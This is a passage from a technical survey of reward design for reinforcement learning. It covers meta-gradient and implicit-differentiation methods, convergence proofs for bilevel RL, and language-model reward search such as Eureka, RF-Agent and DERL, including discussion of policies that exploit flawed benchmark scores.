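The last factor now covers every update the agent has made since it was created. Computing it exactly would mean storing and differentiating thousands of updates, which Zheng and colleagues call infeasible. They differentiate through only the last five updates and use a second network to estimate the objective return for the rest of the agent's life. The method therefore accounts for an action's long-term consequences, but it ignores how a reward affects the policy more than five updates later.

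The reward network has a memory of the whole life, which allows it to treat the same action differently over time. It learned several strategies:

- In Random ABC it rewarded trying A and C once each, then rewarded only the better of the two. It discouraged B throughout.
- In a building with four rooms and a hidden goal, it rewarded visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then stopped. Two standard curiosity bonuses kept attracting the agent elsewhere after it had found the goal.
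- In a room where the agent needs a key to open any box, it led agents to fetch the key, although the key itself is worth nothing. Agents with the objective reward never learned to open a box.
- When A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, it began to penalise the current favourite a few episodes before the swap. This made the policy less certain, so the agent adapted faster.

Scoring over the agent's whole lifetime instead of a single episode helped in all of these environments except four rooms, where the agent can explore within one episode. Removing the network's memory hurt performance more widely.

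The transfer tests explain the earlier finding that these rewards can help other kinds of agent. Zheng and colleagues swapped the left and right actions and the up and down actions, added diagonal moves, or replaced the policy-gradient agent with a Q-learner. The rewards from Random ABC remained useful each time, because they depend on what happens to the agent and not on which action caused it. RL², a rival method that learns a policy with memory and reuses that policy in each new life, did better than the learned reward when nothing changed. It did poorly when the directions were reversed, and it cannot be applied to a different set of actions or a different learning algorithm.

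The settings given for Random ABC imply that finding one reward took about 256 million training steps. A lifetime in its five-by-five room lasts at most 500 steps, so this amounts to more than half a million lifetimes.

### Differentiating at the end of training

If the agent has finished learning, the solver does not need to know how it got there. At the inner optimum, $\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*(\eta),\eta) = 0$. This holds for every $\eta$, so its derivative with respect to $\eta$ is also zero, and rearranging gives

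$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\eta} = -\left(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}L\right)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\theta\eta}L$$

This method is called implicit differentiation. In the example, $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}L$ is $-\tau q(1-q)$ and $\nabla^2_{\theta\eta}L$ is $q(1-q)$, so the formula gives the full response, $1/\tau$, without needing a record of past updates. The formula is hard to apply to large policies because it requires inverting $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}L$, called the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a policy with a million parameters.

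Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, approximate the inverse with the first few terms of a series. Each term requires only the product of the Hessian with a vector, which standard software can compute without storing the matrix. Their method, BARFI, is meant for a designer who has added an auxiliary reward by intuition and doesn't know whether it helps. The guidance reward is

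$$r_\phi(s,a) = \phi_1(s,a) + \phi_2(s)\,r_O(s,a) + \phi_3(s)\,r_{\text{aux}}(s,a)$$

where $r_O$ is the objective reward and $r_{\text{aux}}$ the auxiliary one. The solver can lower $\phi_3$ wherever the auxiliary reward misleads the agent. In one grid, the objective reward was 100 at the goal, and the auxiliary reward gave 50 for entering the centre cell. Simply adding the two can lead an agent to circle around the centre forever. BARFI learned to penalise entering it.

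The table shows scores for balancing a pole on a cart (maximum 500) and driving an underpowered car up a hill (maximum 1), two standard control tasks. The good auxiliary rewards favoured the actions of a policy known to work. The bad one for the cart favoured the actions of a very poor policy, and the doubtful one for the car rewarded speed.

| | Cart, good auxiliary | Cart, bad auxiliary | Car, good auxiliary | Car, doubtful auxiliary |
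|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Rewards simply added | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Auxiliary reward used as a potential | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI sacrifices a little performance when the auxiliary reward is good but avoids very poor results when it is bad. The last row is a weak comparison because the cart's auxiliary rewards depend on actions, and the usual guarantee for potentials does not cover such rewards. An agent that earns the same bonus $b$ on two steps in a row receives $\gamma b - b$, which is negative, so the conversion penalizes the behavior the designer meant to encourage. This would explain why the results for the cart are the reverse of what one would expect.

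There is also a way to avoid the Hessian altogether. The solver trains one agent on $L$ and another on $L + cJ$, where $c$ is a small positive number, and compares them at their optima $\theta^*$ and $\theta_c$:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta} \approx \frac{1}{c}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial\eta}(\theta_c,\eta) - \frac{\partial L}{\partial\eta}(\theta^*,\eta)\right]$$

In the example, $\partial L/\partial\eta$ is $q$, the rate of drinking. With $\eta = 0$ and $c = 0.1$, the second agent drinks on 13.54% of steps and the first on 11.92%. The difference divided by 0.1 is 0.162, close to the exact gradient of 0.160. Researchers call this a penalty method. It needs only first derivatives, but dividing by $c$ magnifies any sampling noise in the two rates.

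In *From Data to Rewards*, Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025) tested implicit differentiation on a problem with a known answer. Their inner problem trains a model by policy gradient to produce outputs close to observed data, with an entropy bonus. The outer problem chooses the reward that makes the data most probable under the trained model. For Gaussian noise, they proved that the best penalty on squared error is inversely proportional to the noise variance. With a neural network as the model, the solver started from the wrong penalty and ended close to the right one. However, that reward had a single parameter, so the result is only weak evidence that the method works for rewards with thousands.

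### Bias against cost

LIRPG can learn a reward during the agent's only lifetime, but doing so introduces bias. This bias is probably acceptable when the objective reward arrives within the episode and the agent mainly needs denser feedback, as with the MuJoCo robots, but it is a serious fault when good behaviour requires an initial loss. In Fish-or-Bait, for example, learning to fish takes so long that a solver that evaluates rewards only one update ahead would mostly measure the loss of worms.

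The lifetime method can find such rewards, but only by running through many agent lifetimes. This makes sense if a great many agents will use the result, or if a simulator takes little compute to run.

A different limitation of implicit differentiation is that it evaluates the reward by the policy at the end of training, so it doesn't favour rewards that help the agent learn quickly. The penalty on fish that worked best in the middle range of Fish-or-Bait helped only because the agent would run out of time, so a solver that assumes the agent has finished learning would not favour it. BARFI, by Gupta and colleagues, partly compensates by also learning the agent's discount factor and penalising large values, which favours rewards that give useful feedback straight away.

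An agent that always found the best policy it could represent would, like an unbounded agent, often gain nothing from a new reward. A new reward can help only if something keeps the agent from that policy, such as an entropy bonus, a discount factor different from the designer's, or an algorithm that gets stuck. BARFI helps most in the examples where someone has already added a misleading reward.

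Recording all of the agent's updates, instead of using implicit differentiation, quickly becomes impractical. Gupta and colleagues tried both on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with an exaggerated penalty on effort. Both versions learned to run while the ordinary algorithms did not, but the recorded version needed more memory and computation with every additional update. BARFI's memory use grows only with the number of parameters, though the agent must still nearly converge before each change of reward.

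Qian, Weng and Tan (2023) avoid computing this gradient in *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They fit a reward network so that its summed rewards predict the designer's overall score, train the agent on those rewards for a while, and repeat. This is much simpler and works for scores that are not sums of rewards, but a reward that predicts the score accurately may not help the agent learn.

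### What the convergence proofs assume

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives guarantees for bilevel reinforcement learning with one agent. These guarantees usually bound the number of samples needed to reduce the expected squared gradient of the outer objective to about $\varepsilon$. A small gradient means that no small change to the reward would help much, so the guarantee is for something like a local optimum. *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proved a bound for continuous states and actions. Three papers followed in 2026: *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues), *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal), and *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*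 (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal). The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Result | States and actions | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gaur and colleagues, 2025 | Both continuous | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed entropy bonus | Both finite | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
| Zeng and colleagues, bonus shrinking to zero | Both finite | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ |
| Saxena and colleagues | Both continuous | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
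| Gaur and colleagues, 2026 | Continuous states, finite actions | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the best of these bounds is 10,000 samples, the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ bounds are a million, and the bound for the problem without a permanent entropy bonus is $10^{20}$. The last is far more samples than any experiment could use, but Zeng and colleagues were the first to prove a bound of this kind for that problem.

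Avoiding or reducing the noise in the penalty method lowers the total number of samples from $\varepsilon^{-3}$ to $\varepsilon^{-2}$. The squared error caused by $c$ is proportional to $c^2$, while the sampling error with $B$ samples is proportional to $1/(c^2B)$ because the method divides by $c$. Reducing both to $\varepsilon$ requires $c^2 \approx \varepsilon$ and $B \approx \varepsilon^{-2}$, and with about $\varepsilon^{-1}$ changes of reward the total is $\varepsilon^{-3}$. Saxena and colleagues avoid the division by $c$. With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, so its response to the reward can be computed without a Hessian. Gaur and colleagues keep the penalty in their 2026 paper but evaluate both agents on the same trajectories, so most of the noise cancels when they subtract. Both approaches need only $\varepsilon^{-1}$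 samples per change of reward, which brings the total to $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

These proofs depend on conditions that deep networks often fail to meet. The most important is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz, or PL, condition on the inner problem. If $f(\theta)$ is the agent's loss and $f^*$ its lowest possible value, it requires some constant $\mu > 0$ such that

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla f(\theta)\|^2 \ge \mu\,(f(\theta) - f^*)$$

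for every $\theta$. The slope may then be small only where the policy is nearly optimal, which rules out plateaus and poor local optima. Saxena and colleagues assume it for the agent's loss. The 2025 bound also relies on a condition of this type, which according to Saxena and colleagues applies to a combination of the inner and outer objectives.

Even the agent that eats and drinks breaks this condition. At $\eta = 1$ it should drink half the time. If its log-odds of drinking are −10, it almost never drinks and its loss is 0.35 above the minimum, yet the slope is only about 0.0002. At −20 the slope is smaller still, so no single $\mu$ works everywhere. Zeng and colleagues note that the condition fails for common kinds of policy. In 2026, Gaur and colleagues constructed a smooth policy that can get stuck at a point that is not optimal, even though the agent can represent every value exactly.

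Some earlier proofs also required the inner optimum to be unique, with a single best policy for each reward. Saxena and colleagues allow several, but the one the agent reaches must be isolated, with an invertible Hessian, and it must move smoothly as the reward changes. BARFI also needs an invertible Hessian, which many deep networks do not have. In a network with rectifiers, the most common kind of unit, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged, so the best settings form continuous families. A penalty on large weights can remove this particular problem, but it also changes the optimum slightly.

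Smoothness is easier to satisfy. Saxena and colleagues require rewards, policies and value estimates to change at a bounded rate with their parameters, which most networks do if their weights stay bounded. The 2026 proof by Gaur and colleagues requires more, including a reward with four bounded derivatives. Rectifiers, which the Atari networks in the LIRPG experiments used, do not meet this condition because they have a kink.

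That 2026 proof comes closest to practice because it derives the curvature it needs instead of assuming PL everywhere. It covers neural policies with several layers, but a strong penalty for departing from a reference policy keeps them near their starting point. The proof also requires the policy to have a fixed number of trainable coordinates, regardless of the network's width, and the value network to be able to represent the true values. Zeng and colleagues store the policy as a table, so their result does not cover networks. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) notes that most of these analyses let the agent maximise its reward without constraints such as a limit on cost.

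### Language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, also has two levels. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores. As the language model changes, it produces answers unlike those that people compared, and the reward model may score them inaccurately.

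In the bilevel version, the solver judges the reward by how well it predicts people's choices between answers from the model that the reward itself has trained. If $\Delta$ is the total reward of the first answer minus that of the second, and $Y$ is 1 when people prefer the first and 0 otherwise, the loss for one pair is

$$\log(1+e^{\Delta}) - Y\Delta$$

This loss contains the reward directly, so its gradient has an extra term besides the one that passes through the policy. The designer also starts from people's choices rather than an objective reward, so the argument that a perfect learner should receive the objective reward does not apply.

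The experiments are still small. Zeng and colleagues trained a small language model to write happy tweets, and their method found a substantially better solution than comparable methods did. Other work uses the bilevel form for different parts of training. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) combines learning from worked examples with reinforcement learning, so that the examples help the model earn more reward. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) applies it to textual feedback.

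*Beyond Two-Stage Training* notes that bilevel methods often need too much computation and memory for large models. The penalty method avoids second derivatives but still has this problem, because it must keep two versions of the policy, and training even one takes a lot of computation when the policy is a large language model.

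## Searching over rewards by training and scoring agents

A solver can also improve a reward by proposing several candidates, training an agent on each, scoring the agents by their objective return, and using the scores to decide what to propose next. This doesn't require differentiating through the agent's learning, so it works with any learning algorithm and with scores that have no useful gradient, such as the share of episodes in which a robot opens a drawer. The reward can even be a computer program. Each score reflects a whole training run, while LIRPG looks ahead only one update. However, every candidate needs its own training run, and a low score does not show which part of the reward is at fault.

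### The size of a grid

The simplest solver tries every combination on a grid. If the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features and each weight can take $v$ values, the grid has $v^k$ candidates. With 39 values per weight, adding a fourth hunger level to Fish-or-Bait would have raised the number of candidates from 59,319 to about 2.3 million.

A coarser grid requires fewer training runs, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of weights. The table is based on five values per weight and 35 minutes per training run, which is about how long it took to train a simulated humanoid on one graphics processor (GPU) in the experiments of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026).

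| Features | Candidates | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 3 days |
| 6 | 15,625 | 1 year |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | about 650 years |

Much of that time would go to rewards that closely resemble earlier failures. Most other solvers in this family use earlier scores to choose better candidates.

### Evolving reward programs

Genetic programming is a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with a population of random programs, scores them, and makes new programs from the better ones by changing part of one (mutation) or combining parts of two (crossover). *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) uses this method to search for reward functions.

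The test domain was Hungry-Thirsty, a grid from Singh and colleagues' experiments in which a thirsty agent cannot eat. Suppose one program returns 1 when the agent is fed, and another returns −0.04 when it is thirsty. Crossover could join them into a reward that does both, and mutation could then adjust the 0.04. The solver would train an agent on each new program and keep the programs whose agents ate most.

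Niekum and colleagues wrote the rewards in the programming language Push. Each Push instruction takes its inputs from a stack of earlier results and does nothing if they are missing, so almost any sequence of instructions runs. In ordinary code, a random edit usually breaks the program. Push can express any computable function, so the designer does not have to fix the form of the reward in advance.

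Agents learned better with the evolved rewards than with the task's own reward. Niekum and colleagues suggested that such a search might be especially useful when the agent may face any of several environments, when the environment may change during its life, or when its life is short. In each case the agent lacks information or time, and a reward found by searching over many lives can partly make up for this. But mutation and crossover alter programs without regard to what their parts mean, so the search needs a great many evaluations.

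### Rewards for environments the agent has not seen

An agent trained in one environment often fails in another that differs slightly. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces GERS, a method that searches for rewards that prevent this. GERS is for designers who can train in one environment but get only a score from the others. For example, the developer of a program that looks for weaknesses in computer networks can train it on a test network and watch every step, while a client runs it on a private network and reports only its score.

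The guidance reward adds a weighted sum to the objective reward:

$$\hat r_\nu(s,a) = r_O(s,a) + \nu \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

Here $\phi$ lists the robot's state variables and action values, scaled to comparable sizes, and $\nu$ holds one weight for each. The solver is CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the weights. Each round of the search goes as follows:

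1. The solver draws 60 sets of weights from the distribution.
2. It trains 60 agents in the standard environment, one on each reward, for 81,920 steps. All of them start from the same policy.
3. It runs each trained agent in 25 validation environments, where two physical properties such as mass and friction are between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values. The score is the average total of the objective reward.
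4. It moves the distribution towards the weights that scored best and stretches it in the directions where good weights lie.
5. The best of the 60 policies becomes the starting point for the next round.

After up to 100 rounds, Usaratniwart and colleagues tested the final policy in 100 new environments. The table compares this policy with one trained only on the objective reward in the standard environment, and with domain randomisation, which trains directly in the standard environment and all 25 validation environments.

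| Simulated robot | Objective reward, one environment | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

GERS beat the first policy on all four robots and beat domain randomisation on two, although it never trained in the validation environments. These results are averages over only five runs, and those for HalfCheetah varied widely.

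The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the reward. Training is noisy, so even if all 60 agents used the plain objective reward, some would do better than others in the validation environments. Picking the best agent 100 times over might raise the score a good deal. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running the same selection with an unmodified reward, which would show how much selection alone contributes. The final policy has also trained on a long series of different rewards, so the last reward might not produce the same behaviour in an agent that starts from scratch.

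### Eureka

A random mutation is unlikely to discover that a robot opening a door should first move its hand to the handle. A language model that has read a lot of robotics code can guess this at once. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) kept the evolutionary loop but had GPT-4 write the rewards:

1. The solver gives the model a description of the task and the source code of the environment, without any reward that came with it. The code shows which quantities a reward can use, such as the positions of the hand and the handle.
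2. The model writes 16 reward programs. Each is usually a weighted sum of named components, for example one for reaching the handle and one for pulling it.
3. The solver trains a policy on each program and measures how well it does the task.
4. It keeps the program with the best score.
5. It sends this program back to the model with its score and a summary of how each component changed during training. Ma and colleagues call the summary "reward reflection".
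6. The model writes 16 revised programs, and the loop repeats, for five rounds in all.

The summary provides some of the information missing from a single score. If the reaching component rises during training while the pulling component stays at zero, the agent has learned to touch the handle but not to pull it, so the model can revise the pulling component and leave the reaching component unchanged.

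*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round from an actual run, with eight programs instead of 16. The task was to press a button with a robot arm, and the reward components included reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred on it. After a million training steps each, the policies trained with the eight programs had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. All eight programs ran without errors and came from the same prompt, so reading the code would not have been a reliable way to choose between them.

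In 2023, Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the benchmarks' designers on every task in the Isaac set and on 15 of 20 tasks in the Dexterity set, where two simulated hands handle objects together. Rewards written with the weaker GPT-3.5 did worse but still matched or beat the human rewards on most Isaac tasks. Ma and colleagues also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen. They first taught it to turn the pen to given orientations, then trained it further on spinning.

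Most of the rewards that beat the human-written ones were only weakly correlated with them. The human-written rewards were guidance rewards, designed by experts to make the task easier to learn, so the search had found different and better ways to guide the same agent.

### Trees and roles

Eureka starts each round from the best program of the previous round and discards the rest, even if an earlier round produced a better one. Most of its successors keep more of the history.

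*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the rewards in a tree, where each reward is a revision of the one above it. To decide which reward to revise next, the solver uses a version of UCT, which favours rewards whose revisions have scored well and rewards it has rarely revised. Early in a hard task, every reward may score close to zero, so the rule also includes the language model's rating of how likely each reward is to produce an expert policy.

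The value of a reward is updated with its best revision:

$$Q(s) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s) + \eta \max_{s'} Q(s')$$

where $s'$ ranges over the revisions of $s$ and $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. A mediocre reward that leads to a good one therefore gains value, whereas Eureka would have dropped it. The model also gets specific instructions for each revision. It may have to change the structure of the reward, adjust its weights, borrow components from the best rewards so far, reason about the whole path of revisions that led to it, or write something deliberately different.

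*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the model three roles. The Explorer looks for unusual new terms, the Guardian makes small changes to the best reward to make training steadier, and the Evolver combines two good rewards. All three draw on a pool of the five best rewards found so far. Of the 16 rewards in the second round, the Explorer writes 12 and the other two roles write two each. By the fifth round, the Explorer writes none and the others write eight each. In a task where a robot hand turns an object, the Explorer's rewards had a mean score of 4.9, against 18.8 for the Guardian's and 17.7 for the Evolver's. But in another task, where every reward in the first round scored zero, the Explorer found the first reward that worked.

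Both papers report results on a scale where an agent trained directly on the task score gets 0 and an agent trained on the human-written reward gets 1. Every method in the table trained 80 candidates per task.

| Experiment | Method | Average, all tasks | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o, 7 tasks | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen3-Max, 6 tasks | Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
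| | RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| | R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

The last column leaves out a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet, because this task dominates the averages. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, training on the task score alone gave 0.04 on this task, and training on the human reward gave 0.11. RF-Agent scored 0.79, and dividing its gain over 0.04 by the difference of 0.07 gives 10.7, while no method gets more than about 2.1 on any other task. Without the cabinet task, the order of the methods is the same, but the gaps are much smaller.

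The gap was larger with GPT-4o mini, a weaker language model. Eureka averaged 0.63 and RF-Agent 1.70, and Eureka failed at the cabinet task altogether. Gao and colleagues also used this model on harder two-handed tasks, with up to 512 candidates each. On three of these, including stacking blocks and unscrewing a bottle cap, Eureka's success rate was less than half that of the human reward, while RF-Agent's was equal or slightly higher.

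### A proposer that learns

None of these systems trains the language model, so it can use earlier results only while they are in its prompt. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (DERL), train the model that proposes the rewards, using the scores of the resulting agents as its own reward. The proposer has only half a billion parameters. It learns by policy gradient, which makes the kinds of reward that scored above their batch's average more likely and doesn't require a derivative through the agent's training.

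The agents are also language models. In ALFWorld, a household environment described in text, the proposer combines four quantities: $g_1$ is 1 if the agent completes the task, and $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$ rate its steps in the first, middle and last third of the episode. One reward that it found was

$$g_1 + \frac{g_2\, g_3}{2} - \frac{g_4}{3}$$

An agent that succeeds with step ratings of 0.5, 1 and 0 for the three parts gets $1 + 0.25 - 0 = 1.25$.

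Cheng and colleagues trained agents on four types of household task and tested them on two others. Agents trained only on success completed 29.7% of the new tasks, and agents trained on the plain average of the four quantities completed 30.5%. The completion rate was 56.3% with a published reward that people had designed for this purpose, 65.0% with a reward from DERL, and 76.4% with a variant that changes the reward during training.

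To test whether training the proposer mattered, they compared three proposers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each proposed eight rewards per round for seven rounds, drawing on the same set of possible rewards. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Proposer | Average agent, first round | Average agent, last round | Final agent with the best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
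| Small model, trained on the scores | 75.1 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4o, with the previous scores in its prompt | 76.9 | 77.0 | 77.2 |
| Small model, never trained | 76.1 | 74.8 | 76.5 |
| None (agent rewarded for correct answers) | – | – | 75.8 |

GPT-4o started ahead but did not improve. Because it dates from 2024, the comparison does not show that a small trained proposer would beat a current frontier model.

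A proposer can also raise the average score of its rewards without finding a better one. In one ALFWorld run, the average score on the validation tasks rose from 0.44 in the first round to 0.87 in the fourth, but the best score went from 0.895 to 0.898. The proposer wrote the same reward three times in the fourth round, and that reward's scores ranged from 0.875 to 0.893, so a gain of 0.003 is too small to show an improvement. The proposer mainly learned to stop writing rewards that didn't run or that penalised success.

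### The methods on equal terms

Each of these papers compares methods on its own tasks, with its own language model and its own versions of the competing methods. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, puts 14 published methods into one framework and tests six of them under the same conditions: Eureka, RF-Agent, REvolve, R\*, CARD and RDA. Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, wrote every reward. The table shows how the main alternatives differ from Eureka.

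| Stage | Eureka | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rewards | Revises the best one | REvolve crosses and mutates rewards in several separate populations |
| Screening before training | None | CARD rejects a reward that ranks failed attempts above successful ones |
| Training | From scratch | RDA starts from the best policy so far |
| Judging | Task score | RDA asks a model that can read images to rate frames from a video |
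| Selecting | Keeps the best | REvolve keeps a population, RF-Agent a tree |

Every method except CARD trained 40 policies per search, on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. REvolve did best overall, and no other method consistently beat the rest. Gao and colleagues and Chang and colleagues had both found that RF-Agent outperformed REvolve, but it did not do so here. One possible reason is that a tree of 40 rewards is too small for careful selection to help. Another is that a stronger model needs less guidance to write good rewards, which would fit RF-Agent's larger lead with GPT-4o mini.

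The researchers then switched 30 individual design choices on and off in Eureka, RDA and CARD. Only four clearly helped:

- judging a reward by the policy from the point in training where it earned the most of that reward, instead of the final policy
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- ranking rewards by task success
- keeping the last four exchanges in the prompt

They also built a new method by changing RDA one step at a time, stopping after 24 versions, and ranked two variants of the result against the published methods. The variant that selects rewards by the benchmark's own reward came first, and the one that relies on the image-reading model came second. Both kept their ranks when they left out every task used during development. The gain from 24 quick trials suggests that the published methods are far from the best possible.

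Further rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains, perhaps because the language model mostly adjusted weights and seldom restructured the reward. With 16 candidates in total, trying them all at once or over several rounds made little difference to Eureka's results on seven of ten tasks. On three harder tasks, trying them all at once worked worst. Chang and colleagues also found multiple rounds useful. On a pen task, 40 candidates over five rounds led to a success rate of 75%, compared with 65% for 48 candidates over three rounds.

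### High scores for the wrong behaviour

A search like this needs a reliable score, because it selects whatever raises the score, intended or not. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained robots and rated whether each robot had done its task and whether it had done so naturally. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine of 67 clips earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the raters found all nine unnatural, with the robots flailing their way forward. The researchers then wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned about as much, which showed that the benchmark's reward was at fault. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons,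 enough to cause severe pain.

One answer is to replace the score with a judge that rates video of the robot. The variant using an image-reading model outranked every published method except REvolve. But that ranking used the benchmark scores, so it shows that a judge can stand in for the score, not that it avoids the score's faults. Some of what matters, such as how hard the robot presses, also isn't visible on video. Human ratings of success agreed well with the benchmark on simple arm tasks (rank correlation 0.78), but poorly on tasks with patients (0.36) and humanoids (0.26). The model's ratings matched the benchmark least well for the best policies, which are the most important to tell apart in a search. The researchers recommend giving the judge measurements such as speed and contact force as well as the video.

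Another answer is to specify how the robot should move as well as what it should achieve. In *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra design behaviours for four robots. In one condition, it only revised rewards, in the style of Eureka. In another, it first created a reference motion, rewarded the robot for following it, and revised both the motion and the reward after watching the result. In a study with 57 participants, behaviours from the first condition were rated 2.10 on average, and those from the second 3.97. When the reference motion stayed fixed, the average rating was 3.60.

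When the researchers simply asked GPT-6 Astra to solve the tasks by reinforcement learning, it added reference motions unprompted in 16 of 19 tasks, and the ratings averaged 3.61. So even with a frontier model, revising the reward alone was a poor way to get behaviour that people liked.

A faulty score becomes more of a problem as search improves, because better search exploits the faults more effectively. A reward can also be overfitted to a flawed objective in less visible ways.

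### The cost of many trainings

Eureka trains 80 policies to find one reward, RF-Agent up to 512, and the standard form of DERL between 40 and 128. GERS uses up to 490 million training steps, about 16 times as many as the agent it is compared with. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, one reward search for a humanoid took about 24 hours on a GPU. Gao and colleagues say these methods require a lot of computation and that their own method does not reduce the number of training runs.

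The trainings within a round can run at the same time, which shortens the wait but not the bill. Some methods do reduce the bill:

- CARD trains one reward per round instead of eight. It used about a tenth of the training steps and did worse than the others, but by less than the researchers expected.
- Cheng and colleagues halved the number of proposals per round on GSM8K without losing accuracy.
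- Li and colleagues needed at most three trainings per task with reference motions.

Screening rewards before training now seems less useful. Researchers from Edinburgh and Anthropic checked whether each of about 600 rewards from Claude Opus 5 scored an expert policy higher than a random one, and all of them passed.

The computation used in these searches might do more good elsewhere. None of the searches meets a standard like Bratman and colleagues' strong mitigation, which counts the time spent improving the reward. The GERS paper argues that its baseline had stopped improving, so more training would not have helped, but a designer could also have used the extra computation for a larger network or a better algorithm. Cheng and colleagues gave all their proposers the same budget, but did not give it to the agent trained only on correct answers.

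*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses a modest learning algorithm for its simpler tasks because a stronger one solves several of them with almost any reasonable reward. One would expect this from Sorg's comparison of bounded and unbounded agents. A designer with access to the stronger algorithm should probably try it before searching for a reward.

### Tasks the model may already know

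The standard robot tasks and their human-written rewards are public, so a language model may have been trained on them, even if the prompt leaves them out. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists this among its limitations. If the model is partly reproducing a known solution, the results will overstate how well it can design rewards for new tasks.

The researchers measured how far the rewards were from the benchmark's own, on a scale where 0 means that two rewards favour the same policies. On ten robot-arm tasks, most methods produced rewards at a distance of about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. This similarity could come from memorisation of the benchmark's rewards or from common sense, since anyone designing a reward for picking up an object would probably reward the hand for moving towards it.

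The model may have remembered the benchmark's own reward at the start, but the later rounds of search did not improve the policies by recovering it. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance between the generated rewards and the benchmark's clearly shrank in one and grew in ten. Rewards closer to the benchmark's also did not score noticeably better.

New robots are a better test of whether the model relies on memory. Two of the four robots in the study by Li and colleagues, an ostrich and a gorilla, were newly designed by GPT-6 Astra. When the model only revised rewards, the ratings were 2.79 for the Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, 2.01 for a small existing robot called MicroDuck, 2.00 for the ostrich and 1.59 for the gorilla. The decline is consistent with the model relying on memory, but it is weak evidence because the robots also had different bodies and partly different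 tasks.

Cheng and colleagues ran a cleaner test, although with their small trained proposer rather than a large model that writes code. In their mathematics experiments, they took a quantity that rewards the agent for formatting its answer correctly, reversed its sign so that it penalised correct formatting, and reran the search. The proposer learned to give it a negative weight, which turned it back into a reward. The final agent solved 77.8% of the problems, compared with 75.8% for an agent rewarded only for correct answers. The proposer could not have memorised this solution, because the reversed quantity did not exist before the experiment.

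## Designing a reward for behaviour specified in advance

Eureka and similar methods have to find good behaviour as well as a reward that produces it. Sometimes the designer already knows what the agent should do. A teacher may know which study habits work, and an online shop may want customers to write reviews. The designer then has a target policy and needs a reward that leads the agent to adopt it.

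A reward is useful when the designer cannot program the target policy into the agent, as with students and customers, or when the agent has to learn the behaviour itself.

### Linear constraints

An agent strictly prefers the target policy $\pi$ if the target action in every state is worth more than any other action, assuming that the agent follows $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q^\pi(s,a) + \delta \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every action } a \ne \pi(s)$$

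The positive margin $\delta$ rules out ties. The designer only has to compare $\pi$ with policies that differ from it in one state, because if changing the action in any single state doesn't improve a policy, no combination of changes does either.

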